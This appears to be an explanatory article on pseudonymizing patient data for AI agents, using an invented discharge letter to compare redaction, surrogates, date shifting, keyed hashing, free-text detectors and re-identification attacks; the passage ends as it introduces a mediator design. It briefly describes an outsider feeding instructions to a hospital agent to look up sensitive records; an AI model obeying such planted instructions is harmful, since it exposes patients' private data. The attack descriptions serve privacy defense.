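# Pseudonymizing sensitive data for AI agents: privacy, usefulness and human oversight

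## What does it mean to pseudonymize data for an AI agent?

Pseudonymizing a record means replacing names and other identifying details with stand-ins while keeping the means to reverse the replacement. Medical researchers have long used pseudonymized records to follow one patient over several years without learning who the patient is. The same technique can keep the identifying details in a confidential file from an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as databases, e-mail or web search.

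Hospitals are already using such agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, which found that 28% of health organizations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Imprivata, a digital security company with a commercial interest in the results, conducted the survey, so the figures are better evidence of a general trend than of exact adoption rates.

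### One letter, three versions

Suppose a hospital gives an agent this invented discharge letter:

> Helen Marsh, record no. 4471902, born 14 June 1988, postcode LZ4 7QN. Occupation: harbor pilot. In hospital from 3 March to 9 March 2026. Diagnosis: Takayasu arteritis. Ms. Marsh takes methotrexate once a week. On 8 March Dr. Owen Pryce added trimethoprim for a urinary infection. Dr. Pryce wants to see Ms. Marsh again two weeks after discharge.

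Takayasu arteritis is a rare inflammation of the large arteries. The agent must summarize the letter for the family doctor, check the drugs for interactions and book the follow-up visit. Methotrexate and trimethoprim are dangerous together because they can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. The agent can find this interaction without knowing who the patient is, but it needs to know that to book the visit.

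The name and the record number are direct identifiers because each singles out Helen Marsh by itself. Her date of birth, postcode, occupation, diagnosis and dates of stay are quasi-identifiers, which single her out only in combination. Many people share her date of birth, and a large port may employ dozens of pilots, but there is probably only one harbor pilot born on that date who has Takayasu arteritis. The distinction is less firm than the terms suggest. NIST's *SP 800-188* (2023), the US standards agency's guide to de-identifying government data, warns that "all information is potentially identifying information".

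De-identification is the general term for removing or altering such details so that a record is harder to tie to a person. Redaction, the bluntest form, deletes a value or covers it with a uniform mark. With both names blacked out, the last sentence of the letter becomes "XXXX wants to see XXXX again", and the reader has to guess which is the doctor. Generalization replaces an exact value with a broader one. The birth date becomes "aged 35 to 44", the postcode becomes a county, and "harbor pilot" becomes "transport worker". The hospital could also change the diagnosis to "a disease of the blood vessels", but this would make the summary less useful to the family doctor.

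Pseudonymization keeps the people in the letter apart. One way to do it is with placeholders, which are obviously artificial:

> [PERSON_1], record no. [RECORD_1], born [DATE_1], postcode [POSTCODE_1]. Occupation: harbor pilot. In hospital from [DATE_2] to [DATE_3]. Diagnosis: Takayasu arteritis. [PERSON_1] takes methotrexate once a week. On [DATE_4] [PERSON_2] added trimethoprim for a urinary infection. [PERSON_2] wants to see [PERSON_1] again two weeks after discharge.

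Another is with surrogates, realistic false values that read like the original:

> Ruth Calder, record no. 8305516, born 3 May 1988, postcode LZ9 2HB. Occupation: harbor pilot. In hospital from 20 January to 26 January 2026. Diagnosis: Takayasu arteritis. Ms. Calder takes methotrexate once a week. On 25 January Dr. Simon Hale added trimethoprim for a urinary infection. Dr. Hale wants to see Ms. Calder again two weeks after discharge.

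Every date in the surrogate version is 42 days earlier than the true one, so the stay still lasts six days and the antibiotic still starts the day before discharge. The placeholder version loses both facts. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) describes a similar system for shielding what users send to remote models. A program on the user's side shifts all the dates in a document by the same offset, encrypts values that have a fixed format, such as phone and card numbers, and swaps names and places for others of the same kind. *SurrogateShield* (2026) argues for realistic values on the grounds that a model given damaged text returns a correspondingly damaged answer. But a reader who doesn't know about the replacement may take Ruth Calder for a real patient. NIST advises organizations to document the technique clearly, especially when they use realistic names.

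For either version, the hospital keeps a mapping table, the protected list that links each stand-in to its original value. The table allows restoration, which means putting the original values back into the agent's answer or a tool call. If the agent proposes a visit for Ruth Calder on 9 February, restoration changes this to a visit for Helen Marsh on 23 March. Anyone who obtains the table can reverse the pseudonymization, so NIST wants it "highly protected".

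Both versions leave the occupation and diagnosis unchanged. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare condition. The clinic can remove all 18 categories of detail listed in the US health privacy rule, HIPAA, and still know that the record points to one person. Helen Marsh's occupation and diagnosis could similarly point to her.

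For the same reason, destroying the mapping table would not anonymize her letter. Anonymization means altering data so that no one can reasonably tie it to a person, and a colleague at the port could still recognize her. NIST almost entirely avoids the word and prefers "de-identification", because nobody can rule out that other data would identify people. Its guide gives the example of medical test results without names or patient numbers. They look anonymous, but someone could identify the patients by joining the results to a list of who was in which room at what time.

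Authorities disagree about what "pseudonymization" covers. The *De-Identification Handbook*, a guide to health data standards, notes that the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, extends the term to the treatment of quasi-identifiers such as age ranges, while NIST and the international standards organization ISO use it more narrowly. Utrecht University's *What are pseudonymisation and anonymisation?* warns researchers that replacing names and storing the key securely does not necessarily satisfy European law, because indirect details may still identify someone. Neither version of the letter is fully pseudonymized by that wider standard.

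### What an agent adds

A doctor who pastes the letter into a chat window and asks whether the two drugs interact sends one text and gets one answer. An agent given the whole job may open Helen Marsh's earlier records to see what else she takes, query a drug database, look through Dr. Pryce's calendar and add an appointment.

*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in an environment built to mirror a hospital record system. At each turn, the model receives the task and the complete history of the run so far. It may produce some reasoning before it issues one or more tool calls, and the results are added to the history for the next turn.

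As a result, the model receives a name again at every step after it first appears, and new names keep arriving as the agent opens more records. Pseudonymizing only the letter is therefore not enough. If the letter contains [PERSON_1] but an older clinic note contains "Helen Marsh", the name still leaks, and the agent may not recognize that both refer to the same person.

Some agents also keep memory. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that can search a user's past conversations and store facts the user asks it to keep. Details from Helen Marsh's letter could then reappear in a task weeks later.

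An agent's run also leaves a trace, the stored record of its inputs, tool calls, results, outputs and any visible reasoning. The software behind *PhysicianBench* records every model response, tool call and result so that researchers can work out what went wrong. A similar trace for Helen Marsh's discharge would contain the letter, whatever the agent read in her older files, and the booking.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers several of these points in its *Tech Futures* report on agentic AI (2026). The report lists new risks, including agents that process more personal information than the task requires and agents that infer sensitive facts nobody intended them to infer. It places much of the responsibility on design, particularly on which data and tools an organization lets the agent access.

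### From whom is the data hidden?

Pseudonymization does much more against some parties than against others.

Many organizations worry most about the model provider, the company that runs the model on its own servers. *SurrogateShield* argues that even under a strong contract, the data remain on a third party's machines, where a breach, a subpoena, a dishonest insider or a later change of policy could expose them. Pseudonymization can greatly reduce this exposure. If the hospital replaces the identifiers before sending the letter, the provider receives [PERSON_1] and the mapping table stays at the hospital. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of tools that do this, warns that quasi-identifiers may remain and that a single missed name defeats the safeguard.

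A hospital can also run the model itself instead of using an outside provider. The Hokkaido agent uses a publicly released model on one server inside the hospital's closed network, because the hospital does not allow patient data to be processed outside that network. This keeps the letter from an outside company, but the hospital still has to decide which staff may read it and what the logs contain.

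Outside tools need different information. A drug-interaction database needs the words "methotrexate" and "trimethoprim" and nothing about the patient. The booking system needs the patient's real name, so the hospital's software has to restore it for that one call.

Unapproved tools are a harder case. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes how Otter.ai, a transcription tool, joined a hospital's online liver-disease meeting in September 2024 through the personal calendar of a physician who had left the hospital more than a year before. The tool recorded a discussion of seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatments. It then automatically e-mailed a summary and access to the transcript to a list of 65 people, 12 of whom appear to have left the hospital. Pseudonymizing files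 would have made no difference, because the doctors were saying the names aloud. The Commissioner's office recommended access controls, such as revoking calendar invitations when staff leave and requiring the host to admit each participant manually.

Access control is also the main protection against other users of the same agent. The doctor who asked for Helen Marsh's summary will see her real name restored in the answer, so the system has to keep that answer from colleagues with no reason to read it. Stand-ins help a little if users share the agent's memory, because a nurse who finds a saved note about [PERSON_1] learns less than she would from the original.

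People also read the trace, including developers, security staff and the reviewers who check an agent's decisions before or after they take effect. Pseudonymization can hide Helen Marsh's name from all of them if the system stores the text as the model received it. If the system logs the booking call after restoring her name, the trace will contain it.

Finally, pseudonymization hides the name from the agent itself. An agent cannot disclose a name it never received, even when an outsider has taken control of it. Bettelheim reports that security experts fear this kind of attack, in which someone feeds instructions to an agent working under a physician and has it look up sensitive information. The protection is partial. The agent does not receive the name "Helen Marsh", but it still receives the details that she is a harbor pilot and has a rare disease, and it may be able to identify her from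 these with a web search.

### Privacy, usefulness and oversight

The hospital wants privacy, usefulness and oversight, and these aims can conflict. Privacy means keeping Helen Marsh's identity from anyone who does not need it. Usefulness means getting the summary, the drug check and the booking right. Oversight means that a person can find out what the agent did and correct it.

Generalizing her occupation to "transport worker" helps protect her privacy but removes a fact that would help the family doctor judge whether she is fit to go back to work. According to NIST, every process that limits disclosure introduces some inaccuracy, and people who analyze de-identified data often cannot tell whether the process has added serious error. Pseudonyms also limit oversight. A reviewer who sees in the trace that the agent booked [PERSON_1] with [PERSON_2] can check that the visit falls two weeks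 after discharge, but not that the appointment went to the right patient. Real names in the trace would let the reviewer check this, but they would also reveal her identity to everyone who reads it.

Duke University's health system in North Carolina has had to pursue all three aims on a large scale. Its agent, Scout, answers a clinician's question about one patient by searching notes, laboratory results, medications and reports in several steps. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users, covering 37,002 patient records, between September 2025 and August 2026. Scout's usefulness is fairly well established, since it cut task time by 37.6% in a randomized trial across seven specialties.

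Duke confined each task to a single patient's record, and Scout kept no memory between tasks during the study. Security testers tried to extract data across patients and failed. They also found that an early standalone version relied on the hospital's record system to limit who could see which patient, without enforcing those limits itself, and that the audit logs needed independent verification. Duke fixed both problems before the wider launch, and prompts and responses now go into a log index for protected health information. When Yeh and colleagues studied the logs, they generated a pseudonymous key for each user. The model that categorized the prompts received their text, but not the patient's chart or the raw record number.

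Scout cites a source for each claim, and clinicians can check the claim by opening the note or data point behind it. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task noticed that the model occasionally misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the task so that Scout copies medication details word for word and doesn't calculate doses. No faulty summary reached a patient's chart.

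Those reviewers could probably have caught the error in a pseudonymized chart too, because the evidence was in the doses, not the patient's name. A medication list copied from another patient's file would be harder to catch in such a chart, at least for a reviewer without access to the mapping table.

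## Which de-identification techniques come from health records research, and how well do they work?

Health researchers have developed separate techniques for tables and for free text. A hospital knows which column of a table holds the birth dates, but a name can appear in any sentence of a letter like Helen Marsh's, so a program has to find it before replacing it. The best programs now find nearly all names in some kinds of text, but records contain so many identifying details that even rare misses add up.

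Much of this research responds to HIPAA, which restricts what US hospitals may do with health data but lifts those restrictions for de-identified data.

### HIPAA's two routes

Guidance from HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to meet the standard. In the simpler one, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that concern the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, record numbers, internet addresses, fingerprints and full-face photographs. It also includes every place smaller than a state, although the hospital may keep the first three digits of a US postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital may keep only the year of any date tied to the patient, and it must record all ages over 89 as "90 or older". The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic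 or code.

Safe Harbor would remove Helen Marsh's name, record number and postcode from her letter. It would reduce her birth date to 1988 and the dates of her hospital stay to 2026. Dr. Pryce's name could stay, because the rule doesn't require hospitals to remove staff names. But, like the placeholder version, the result would hide the length of her stay and the timing of the antibiotic from the family doctor.

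Safe Harbor's second condition is that the hospital must not have "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify the patient. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Likewise, a hospital that realized how few harbor pilots the local port employs would have to remove that occupation from Helen Marsh's record. The condition is fairly weak, because a hospital can know that researchers have re-identified patients in similar data and still meet it.

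The other route is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person in the data is "very small", and document the analysis. The expert must consider the data alone and in combination with other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no numerical limit for the risk. Because new data sources keep appearing, some experts certify a dataset only for a limited period.

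HHS suggests that experts look at how stable a detail is, how sharply it distinguishes people, and whether it appears next to a name in some other source. A birth date carries more risk than a blood glucose reading because it never changes and appears in public registers, while glucose readings change from day to day and rarely appear outside medical records. Year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a postal code together single out about 0.04% of US residents, by an estimate that HHS cites. Using the full birth date and five-digit code instead singles out over half. The price of a register also affects the risk. When HHS wrote the guidance, North Carolina gave away its voter list and Wisconsin charged more than $15,000, so the same data carried more risk in North Carolina.

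The emphasis on the recipient is useful for AI agents. An agent that can search the web has access to far more outside information than one confined to a hospital's network, so an expert could reasonably approve a letter for the confined agent but reject it for the one with web access. HHS accepts that some risk remains under both de-identification routes.

### Making rows in a table look alike

An expert who finds the risk too high can delete values, generalize them, or replace them with equally precise but slightly wrong ones, such as an age that is off by up to two years. Differential privacy, a stricter method, adds random noise in a way that gives a mathematical privacy guarantee. Experts often use k-anonymity to judge whether the changes are enough. A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 other rows.

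Suppose the hospital wants to release six patients' ages, postcodes and diagnoses. Helen Marsh, aged 37, is in the second row.

| Exact age | Exact postcode | Released age | Released postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | LZ4 2BD | 30–39 | LZ4 | Asthma |
| 37 | LZ4 7QN | 30–39 | LZ4 | Takayasu arteritis |
| 39 | LZ4 5RW | 30–39 | LZ4 | Migraine |
| 61 | LZ9 1CF | 60–69 | LZ9 | Lung cancer |
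| 64 | LZ9 4MT | 60–69 | LZ9 | Lung cancer |
| 68 | LZ9 8HJ | 60–69 | LZ9 | Lung cancer |

With exact ages and postcodes, every row is unique. In the released columns, each row matches two others, so the table is 3-anonymous. A neighbor who knows Helen Marsh's age and postcode, and that she is in the table, can't tell which of the first three rows is hers.

The 64-year-old has less protection. His neighbor can't tell which row is his either, but all three candidates have lung cancer, so the neighbor learns his diagnosis anyway. l-diversity prevents this by requiring each group of matching rows to contain at least l different values in the sensitive column. The first group has three diagnoses but the second has one, so the table is only 1-diverse.

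The hospital could merge the groups by releasing every age as 30–69 and every postcode as LZ. All six rows would then match, with four diagnoses among them, which makes the table 6-anonymous and 4-diverse. But the ages and postcodes would be nearly useless, and a neighbor who guessed lung cancer would still be right half the time. Stricter versions of l-diversity also limit how common any one value can be within a group.

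Both measures depend on what the hospital assumes an outsider knows. In the table, age and postcode are quasi-identifiers and diagnosis is the secret, but a colleague who already knows that Helen Marsh has Takayasu arteritis can pick out her row. HHS sets no general value for k because the right value depends on who will receive the data.

The assumption is even harder to make for a letter, which has no fixed columns. A letter may mention a patient's job or a daughter's wedding, and the hospital can't easily count how many other patients match those details. k-anonymity is therefore more useful when an agent queries a table than when it reads clinical notes.

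### Shifting dates and hashing record numbers

Safe Harbor's rule on dates removes information that doctors often need. Date shifting, as in the surrogate version of Helen Marsh's letter, keeps more of it. The hospital picks a different random number of days for each patient and shifts all of that patient's dates by that number. Dates chosen independently at random can contradict each other. Marsh's shift of 42 days is six weeks, so it also preserves the days of the week. Evert (2026), in slides comparing ways to mask text, recommends consistent shifting along with realistic surrogates and says the result is suitable as input for a language model.

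Anyone who knows one true date can undo the shift. If Helen Marsh told a colleague that she went into hospital on 3 March, and the colleague reads 20 January in the letter, the colleague can work out every other date by subtraction. Using a separate shift for each patient limits the exposure to her records, but then nobody can tell from the shifted data that 20 patients caught the same infection in one week. A hospital that shifts dates probably also needs an expert's approval, because Safe Harbor forbids it to release values derived from the listed identifiers.

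A record number should become the same stand-in in every file, so that an agent can tell when two files concern the same patient. A shared mapping table would achieve this, but every system that pseudonymizes data would need access to it. A hash function removes the need for a table because it always gives the same output for the same input. It turns any input into a string of fixed length, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the output.

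That is not enough to protect a short number. An attacker who knows which hash function the hospital used can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look up any stand-in on the list. A single graphics card can compute a billion hashes per second, so this takes ten seconds. Helen Marsh's record number has seven digits, so hashing every possible number would take a hundredth of a second. Names are vulnerable too, since an attacker can hash every name in a phone book.

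Keyed hashing prevents this by mixing a secret into the calculation:

stand-in = HMAC(secret key, identifier)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. An attacker can still list every record number but can't calculate the matching stand-ins without the key. Guessing a random 256-bit key could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

With a keyed hash, the organization has to store only the secret key, not a mapping table, as Nils Gruschka of the University of Oslo notes in workshop slides. A hospital can find the patient behind a pseudonym by hashing its own patient list with the key and looking for a match. Anyone who steals the key can do the same, so it needs as much protection as a mapping table.

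HHS makes the same distinction. It treats an unkeyed hash as an identifying code that the hospital must remove, but allows a keyed hash under Expert Determination if the hospital doesn't share the key with the recipients. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital should instead use a code unrelated to the patient's details, such as a random number.

### Finding identifiers in free text

None of these methods can protect a name the software misses. HHS makes no exception for free text, so a hospital that relies on Safe Harbor must also remove the listed identifiers from letters and notes.

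The oldest detectors use rules written by people. A rule might mark any seven digits after "record no.", or any word on a list of surnames. Such rules work well for values with a regular format, but a surname list containing "Marsh" will also mark the word in a note that a patient walked through a marsh. Trained detectors learn from documents in which people have marked the identifiers, and use the surrounding words to decide whether "Marsh" is a name. A language model can do the same job from written instructions, without marked examples.

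Researchers usually test a detector on documents in which people have marked the identifiers by hand. Recall is the share of the marked identifiers that the detector finds. Precision is the share of the detector's findings that are identifiers. A program that blacked out a whole document would have perfect recall but very low precision. The F-measure combines the two into one score between 0 and 1.

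*A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) describes how these methods developed through public competitions. In 2014, ten teams competed on the records of diabetic patients, and three scored above 0.90. Several of the best systems combined rules with trained models. Two years later, the organizers tested existing systems on psychiatric notes without letting the teams adapt them. The best scored 0.80, the fifth 0.53 and the seventh 0.19. When teams could train on the psychiatric notes, the best score rose to 0.91. A hospital therefore can't assume a detector will do as well on its own notes as in a published test.

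Recent work on Dutch records shows the same problem, mainly for rule-based systems. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, trained a detector on 3,941 reports from two hospitals. It found 98.5% of the identifiers in new reports from those hospitals and 98.6% in reports from a third hospital. The standard rule-based tool for Dutch, which was not tuned to the hospitals, found 55% and 68%. Rules written for one hospital's radiology reports worked well on those reports but poorly on that hospital's pathology reports. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a general detector trained mostly on English, found 34% and 50%. The new detector often missed patients' names when letters referred to them only by first name, because most of its training reports never did this.

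Language models can handle unusual formats better than older tools. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with older tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. The notes contained 5,322 marked identifiers.

- Simple pattern rules found 57% of them, with 96% precision.
- TiDE, a system from Stanford that combines a trained model with rules, found 76%.
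- OpenMed, a trained medical detector, found 80%, with 69% precision.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best F-measure, found 96%, with 88% precision.

The biggest gains came from values such as pager codes and internal phone extensions, which follow no standard pattern but which people can recognize from context. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TiDE, which normally also receives a list of each patient's real details. On a second set of 49 notes with more conventional identifiers, the language models did only slightly better than TiDE, which found about 97% of them with or without the list.

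Some language models also replaced too much text. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98% of the identifiers but wrongly replaced 2,264 other pieces of text, compared with 679 for Sonnet. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements in which several models checked or voted on each other's work, and none had a better F-measure than a single model with good instructions. They suggest this is because the note already contains everything a detector needs, so a second reading adds no information.

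A language model used as the detector has to read the real names. The Texas team ran its models through a cloud service, under a contract that forbids the service from keeping the text. A hospital that pseudonymizes letters because it doesn't want an outside company to receive them would need a detector that runs on its own computers.

### Hiding the names that detectors miss

Suppose a detector misses the last mention of Helen Marsh in her letter. In the placeholder version, the final sentence reads "[PERSON_2] wants to see Ms. Marsh again two weeks after discharge". This is now the only real name in the letter, so anyone can spot it. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* calls this form of protection insecure because every detector misses something, and a malicious reader of a large collection only has to look for the names that remain.

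In the surrogate version, the same sentence reads "Dr. Hale wants to see Ms. Marsh again". A reader who knows that most of the names are false can't be sure that this one is real. Researchers call the approach "hiding in plain sight". *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes its routine use. Stanford finds names with TiDE, replaces them with surrogates of the same gender and has people check samples of the output.

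Builtjes and colleagues build on work by David Carrell and colleagues, who tested how well such names stay hidden. Four people, two from the institution the documents came from and two outsiders, tried to find the real identifiers left in 200 clinical documents. On average they found 27% of them, and most of what they flagged was not a real identifier. The insiders found 32% and the outsiders 22%.

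A machine did considerably better in what Carrell and colleagues call a parrot attack. The attacker obtains 800 de-identified notes and marks everything that looks like an identifier in half of them. Nearly all of these are surrogates that replaced real identifiers found by the hospital's detector. The attacker then trains a new detector on the marked notes. It learns to find the same kinds of identifiers as the hospital's detector and tends to miss the same kinds. When the attacker runs it on the other half of the notes, any identifier it fails to mark is probably one that the hospital missed too, and therefore real. The attacker found 211 of 310 leaked identifiers (68%) but also mistook 191 surrogates for real identifiers. Surrogates thus offer meaningful protection against a curious reader but much less against someone with a large collection of notes and some technical skill.

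The Dutch study had similar results for human readers. Five people examined 100 reports that contained 21 recognizable leaks among 1,039 surrogates. Together they found five leaks, no one found more than three, and each raised between 24 and 55 false alarms. Their success was consistent with random guessing. But Builtjes and colleagues did not try a parrot attack, so the "strong practical protection" they report applies only to attackers who read the reports by eye.

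Consistent surrogates can also make a real name that was missed stand out. If the letter calls the patient Ruth Calder everywhere except in the last sentence, a careful reader may realize that Ms. Marsh is the same person, since only one patient was in hospital. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* proposes randomizing the choice of surrogates, so that one person can appear under several names and an odd one out attracts less attention. This might suit a collection of notes for research, but an agent booking a visit for one patient must be able to link all the names to her.

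When an agent uses hiding in plain sight, the model provider still receives the real name, although the surrogates make that name harder to recognize. The agent might also treat Ruth Calder and Ms. Marsh as two patients.

### The arithmetic of recall

A recall of 99% sounds reassuring, but it describes single values, and a document contains many. If a detector finds each value with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of n values is 1 − rⁿ. For a document with 26 values and a recall of 99%, that is

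1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.23

Nearly one document in four leaks some identifying information. At 95% recall, which Yogarajan and colleagues cite as the field's rule of thumb for acceptable accuracy, 74% of documents do. At 99.9% recall, under 3% do.

Helen Marsh's letter contains 11 names, dates and numbers that a detector should find, counting repeated mentions. A detector with 99% recall has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of them. An agent that reads ten such documents in one task would receive at least one real value about two times in three.

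Some misses are also more serious than others, but recall counts them all equally. *ClinFly* describes a tool that found 443 of 449 identifiers in 50 medical reports, a recall of 99%. Three of the six misses were place names such as Paris. The other three were the maiden name of a patient's mother, which could help a stranger identify the family.

In practice, misses are not independent. A detector that misses an unusual surname on the first page will probably miss it again on the second. As a result, fewer documents leak than the formula predicts, but those that do may leak the same name repeatedly.

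Adding a second detector helps less than it seems, because identifiers that one system misses tend to be difficult for others as well. If two detectors each missed 1% of identifiers independently, both would miss only one in 10,000. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, tested 11 detectors on text before and after a commercial product had replaced some of the identifiers. The detectors found 76% of the original values that the product went on to replace, but only 59% of those it left unchanged.

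Bao and colleagues work for the company that sells the product, and their main finding favors it. The detectors found its surrogates almost as often as the real values (74.7% against 75.9%), and surrogates have to resemble real values this closely to hide leaks. But the product replaced only 78% of the identifiers in a set of English clinical queries and 52% in Spanish case reports, and Bao and colleagues conclude that it can't be used alone.

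### Thirteen detectors at once

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) instead combined as many detectors as they could. They also measured detection, usefulness and leakage on the same documents, whereas most earlier studies had measured them separately.

They began with 15 detectors: a rule-based system, a German tagger, two general models that can look for any category a user names, a multilingual model, two tools for clinical text and eight language models. They recommend combining 13 of them and replacing any text that at least one marks. They left out two language models that were ten to a hundred times slower and did not improve detection.

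The documents were 400 German discharge letters, 1,268 court judgments, 5,994 news and other texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, and 58,636 e-mails from Enron, the failed US energy company. Each document had three versions: the original, one with surrogates and one with placeholders. A keyed hash selected the surrogates, so the same name received the same surrogate in every document. The placeholders had no numbers, unlike those in Helen Marsh's letter, so every person's name became [PERSON].

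The combination found almost all the names of people in three of the four collections, but it also replaced a great deal of harmless text:

| Documents | Recall for people's names | Other text wrongly replaced | Chance that a person is still named in a given document |
|---|---|---|---|
| German discharge letters | 99.98% | 13% | 0.05% |
| Court judgments | 99.6% | 15% | 0.8% |
| News and other texts | 93.5% | 7% | 5.4% |
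| E-mails | 99.1% | 38% | 1.6% |

In the news collection, recall for all types of identifier was 99% in English, 87% in Chinese and 61% in Arabic. Recall for people's names alone was 99%, 93% and 88%.

The detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person in the discharge letters. But 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier when Maier and colleagues counted all the types they had set out to replace. They argue that anyone who releases data should report how many documents and people remain exposed, because an average over words doesn't show this.

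Speed also matters, particularly for an agent that has to wait while software scans each new record. Among combinations of up to three detectors, the most thorough found 99% of the identifiers in the discharge letters but took 58 seconds per letter. A faster combination took 0.3 seconds per letter and found 89%.

#### Surrogates or placeholders?

Maier and colleagues ran other language software on each version to see how much usefulness was lost. Which form did better depended on the task. In the discharge letters, a program that sorts passages into sections scored 0.749 on the original text. Its score fell by 0.072 with surrogates and by only 0.038 with placeholders, perhaps because a neutral placeholder interferes less than a false name. A program that looks for names needs surrogates. Its results on the surrogate version agreed fairly well with those on the original (0.611 on a scale from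 0 to 1), but agreement on the placeholder version was close to zero, mostly because the program does not recognize [PERSON] as a name.

Over-masking did more harm than either form of replacement. Extracting medications from the letters scored only 0.371 even on the original text. When Maier and colleagues replaced only what at least 8 of the 15 detectors had marked, the surrogate version did about as well as the original. When they replaced everything that any detector had marked, the score fell by a small but statistically significant 0.020. For names in court judgments, agreement with the original was 0.90 under the 8-detector rule and 0.48 under the any-detector rule. A hospital that uses many detectors to catch every name therefore loses some medical content.

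The keyed hash also caused errors, because the software treated "Dr. Weber" and "weber" as the same name but "Kay Weber" as a different one. One person could therefore receive two surrogates, and two people called Weber could share one. A person's surrogate changed between documents at a rate of 37.7% in the e-mails and 5.0% in the discharge letters, but Maier and colleagues had themselves inserted the names in the letters, with less variation than real letters contain. An agent that follows a patient through several years of notes could easily lose track of them at such rates.

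#### What the attackers could recover

The main privacy test was linkage, or matching a person across documents by the words that tend to appear around their name. Someone who writes about gas contracts in one e-mail probably does so in others. For each mention of a person, the attacker ranked 3,697 candidates by how similar their surrounding words were. The right person came first 71.98% of the time on the original e-mails and 0.93% of the time after replacement. An attacker who could first train on labeled examples of other people reached 3.94%, which is still 146 times the rate expected by chance, so some risk remains.

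The same attack on the discharge letters did no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence of safety. It succeeded only 2.73% of the time even on the original letters, because most patients appeared in just one letter and all the letters used similar language.

A second attacker guessed that the most common surrogates stood for the most common real surnames. Matching them using a public list of name frequencies identified nobody. The only correct names were ones that the detectors had missed and left in the text.

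Linkage also rose when the detectors missed more names. When Maier and colleagues required two detectors to agree before replacing anything in the e-mails, recall for people fell from 99% to 83%, names left in clear text rose from 152 to 1,816, and linkage rose from 0.93% to 5.09%. When they required all the detectors to agree, recall fell to 4% and linkage reached 25.51%. In a blog post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) advises readers to "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement".

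The evidence for this lesson is good but not quite conclusive, because the settings that caught more names also removed more ordinary words. The recommended combination wrongly replaced 38% of the other text in the e-mails. The linkage attack relies on that text, so some of the protection may have come from masking too much.

In a third test, a language model was given one mention of a person and chose among ten possible names. With surrogates in the court judgments, it was right 11% of the time, about the rate of chance. With placeholders, it was right 34% of the time in the judgments and 63% in the news collection. This is probably because the model had memorized who was in these public texts during training, and false names misled it. In the discharge letters, which are not freely available, it did no better than chance with either form. Surrogates are not inherently safer, because an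 attacker who knows about the method can replace every surrogate with [PERSON] and obtain the placeholder version.

Maier and colleagues left out several plausible attacks. They did not search the web for a patient with an unusual job and a rare disease, which is the obvious way to identify Helen Marsh, repeat the parrot attack, or consider a thief who has the secret key. They also did not use the dates, which all versions left unchanged, although they describe dates as a route to re-identification. The language model chose from a shortlist of ten, so its results don't show how well it could search a whole population. The finding that leaks come from missed identifiers therefore holds for attacks on names, but the study provides little evidence about how easily people can be identified from the rest of the text.

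### When the answer key is wrong

All these recall figures are accurate only if the people who marked the test documents found every identifier. Palacios and colleagues found that their three trained annotators had missed some in the Texas notes, despite instructions to mark local identifiers as well as those on the Safe Harbor list. The language models flagged 414 pieces of text that the annotators had left unmarked, and the usual scoring would count all of them as errors by the models.

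An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers, including abbreviations for the hospital, names of buildings and codes for operating rooms. None of these would identify a child on its own, but a specialist clinic, a rare cancer and a treatment date together might.

Palacios and colleagues then corrected the annotations in the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Sonnet with basic instructions had found 97.2% of the identifiers in these notes according to the original annotations, but 84.7% according to the corrected ones. The drop in an average note would be smaller, because these ten were the worst cases. But the expert added only terms that a model had already flagged, so identifiers that both people and models missed are still uncounted.

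The same doubt applies to the 99.98% recall in the German discharge letters. Maier and colleagues inserted new names into letters that were already de-identified, and their answer key covers only what they inserted. The figure shows that the detectors can find ordinary names in a medical letter, but not how many local abbreviations or nicknames they would miss in a real one.

In Texas, better instructions raised Sonnet's recall on the corrected notes from 84.7% to 98.0%. The new prompt mentioned staff names, pager numbers, hospital abbreviations and buildings. Palacios and colleagues wrote it after studying the model's mistakes on the same set of notes, so it would probably help less elsewhere, and another hospital would have to compile its own list.

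## How is pseudonymization built into an agent's work?

To protect Helen Marsh's identity throughout an agent's run, the hospital needs a program between the outside model and everything else. The program replaces identifiers in whatever goes to the model and restores them when a tool needs them. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a mediator.

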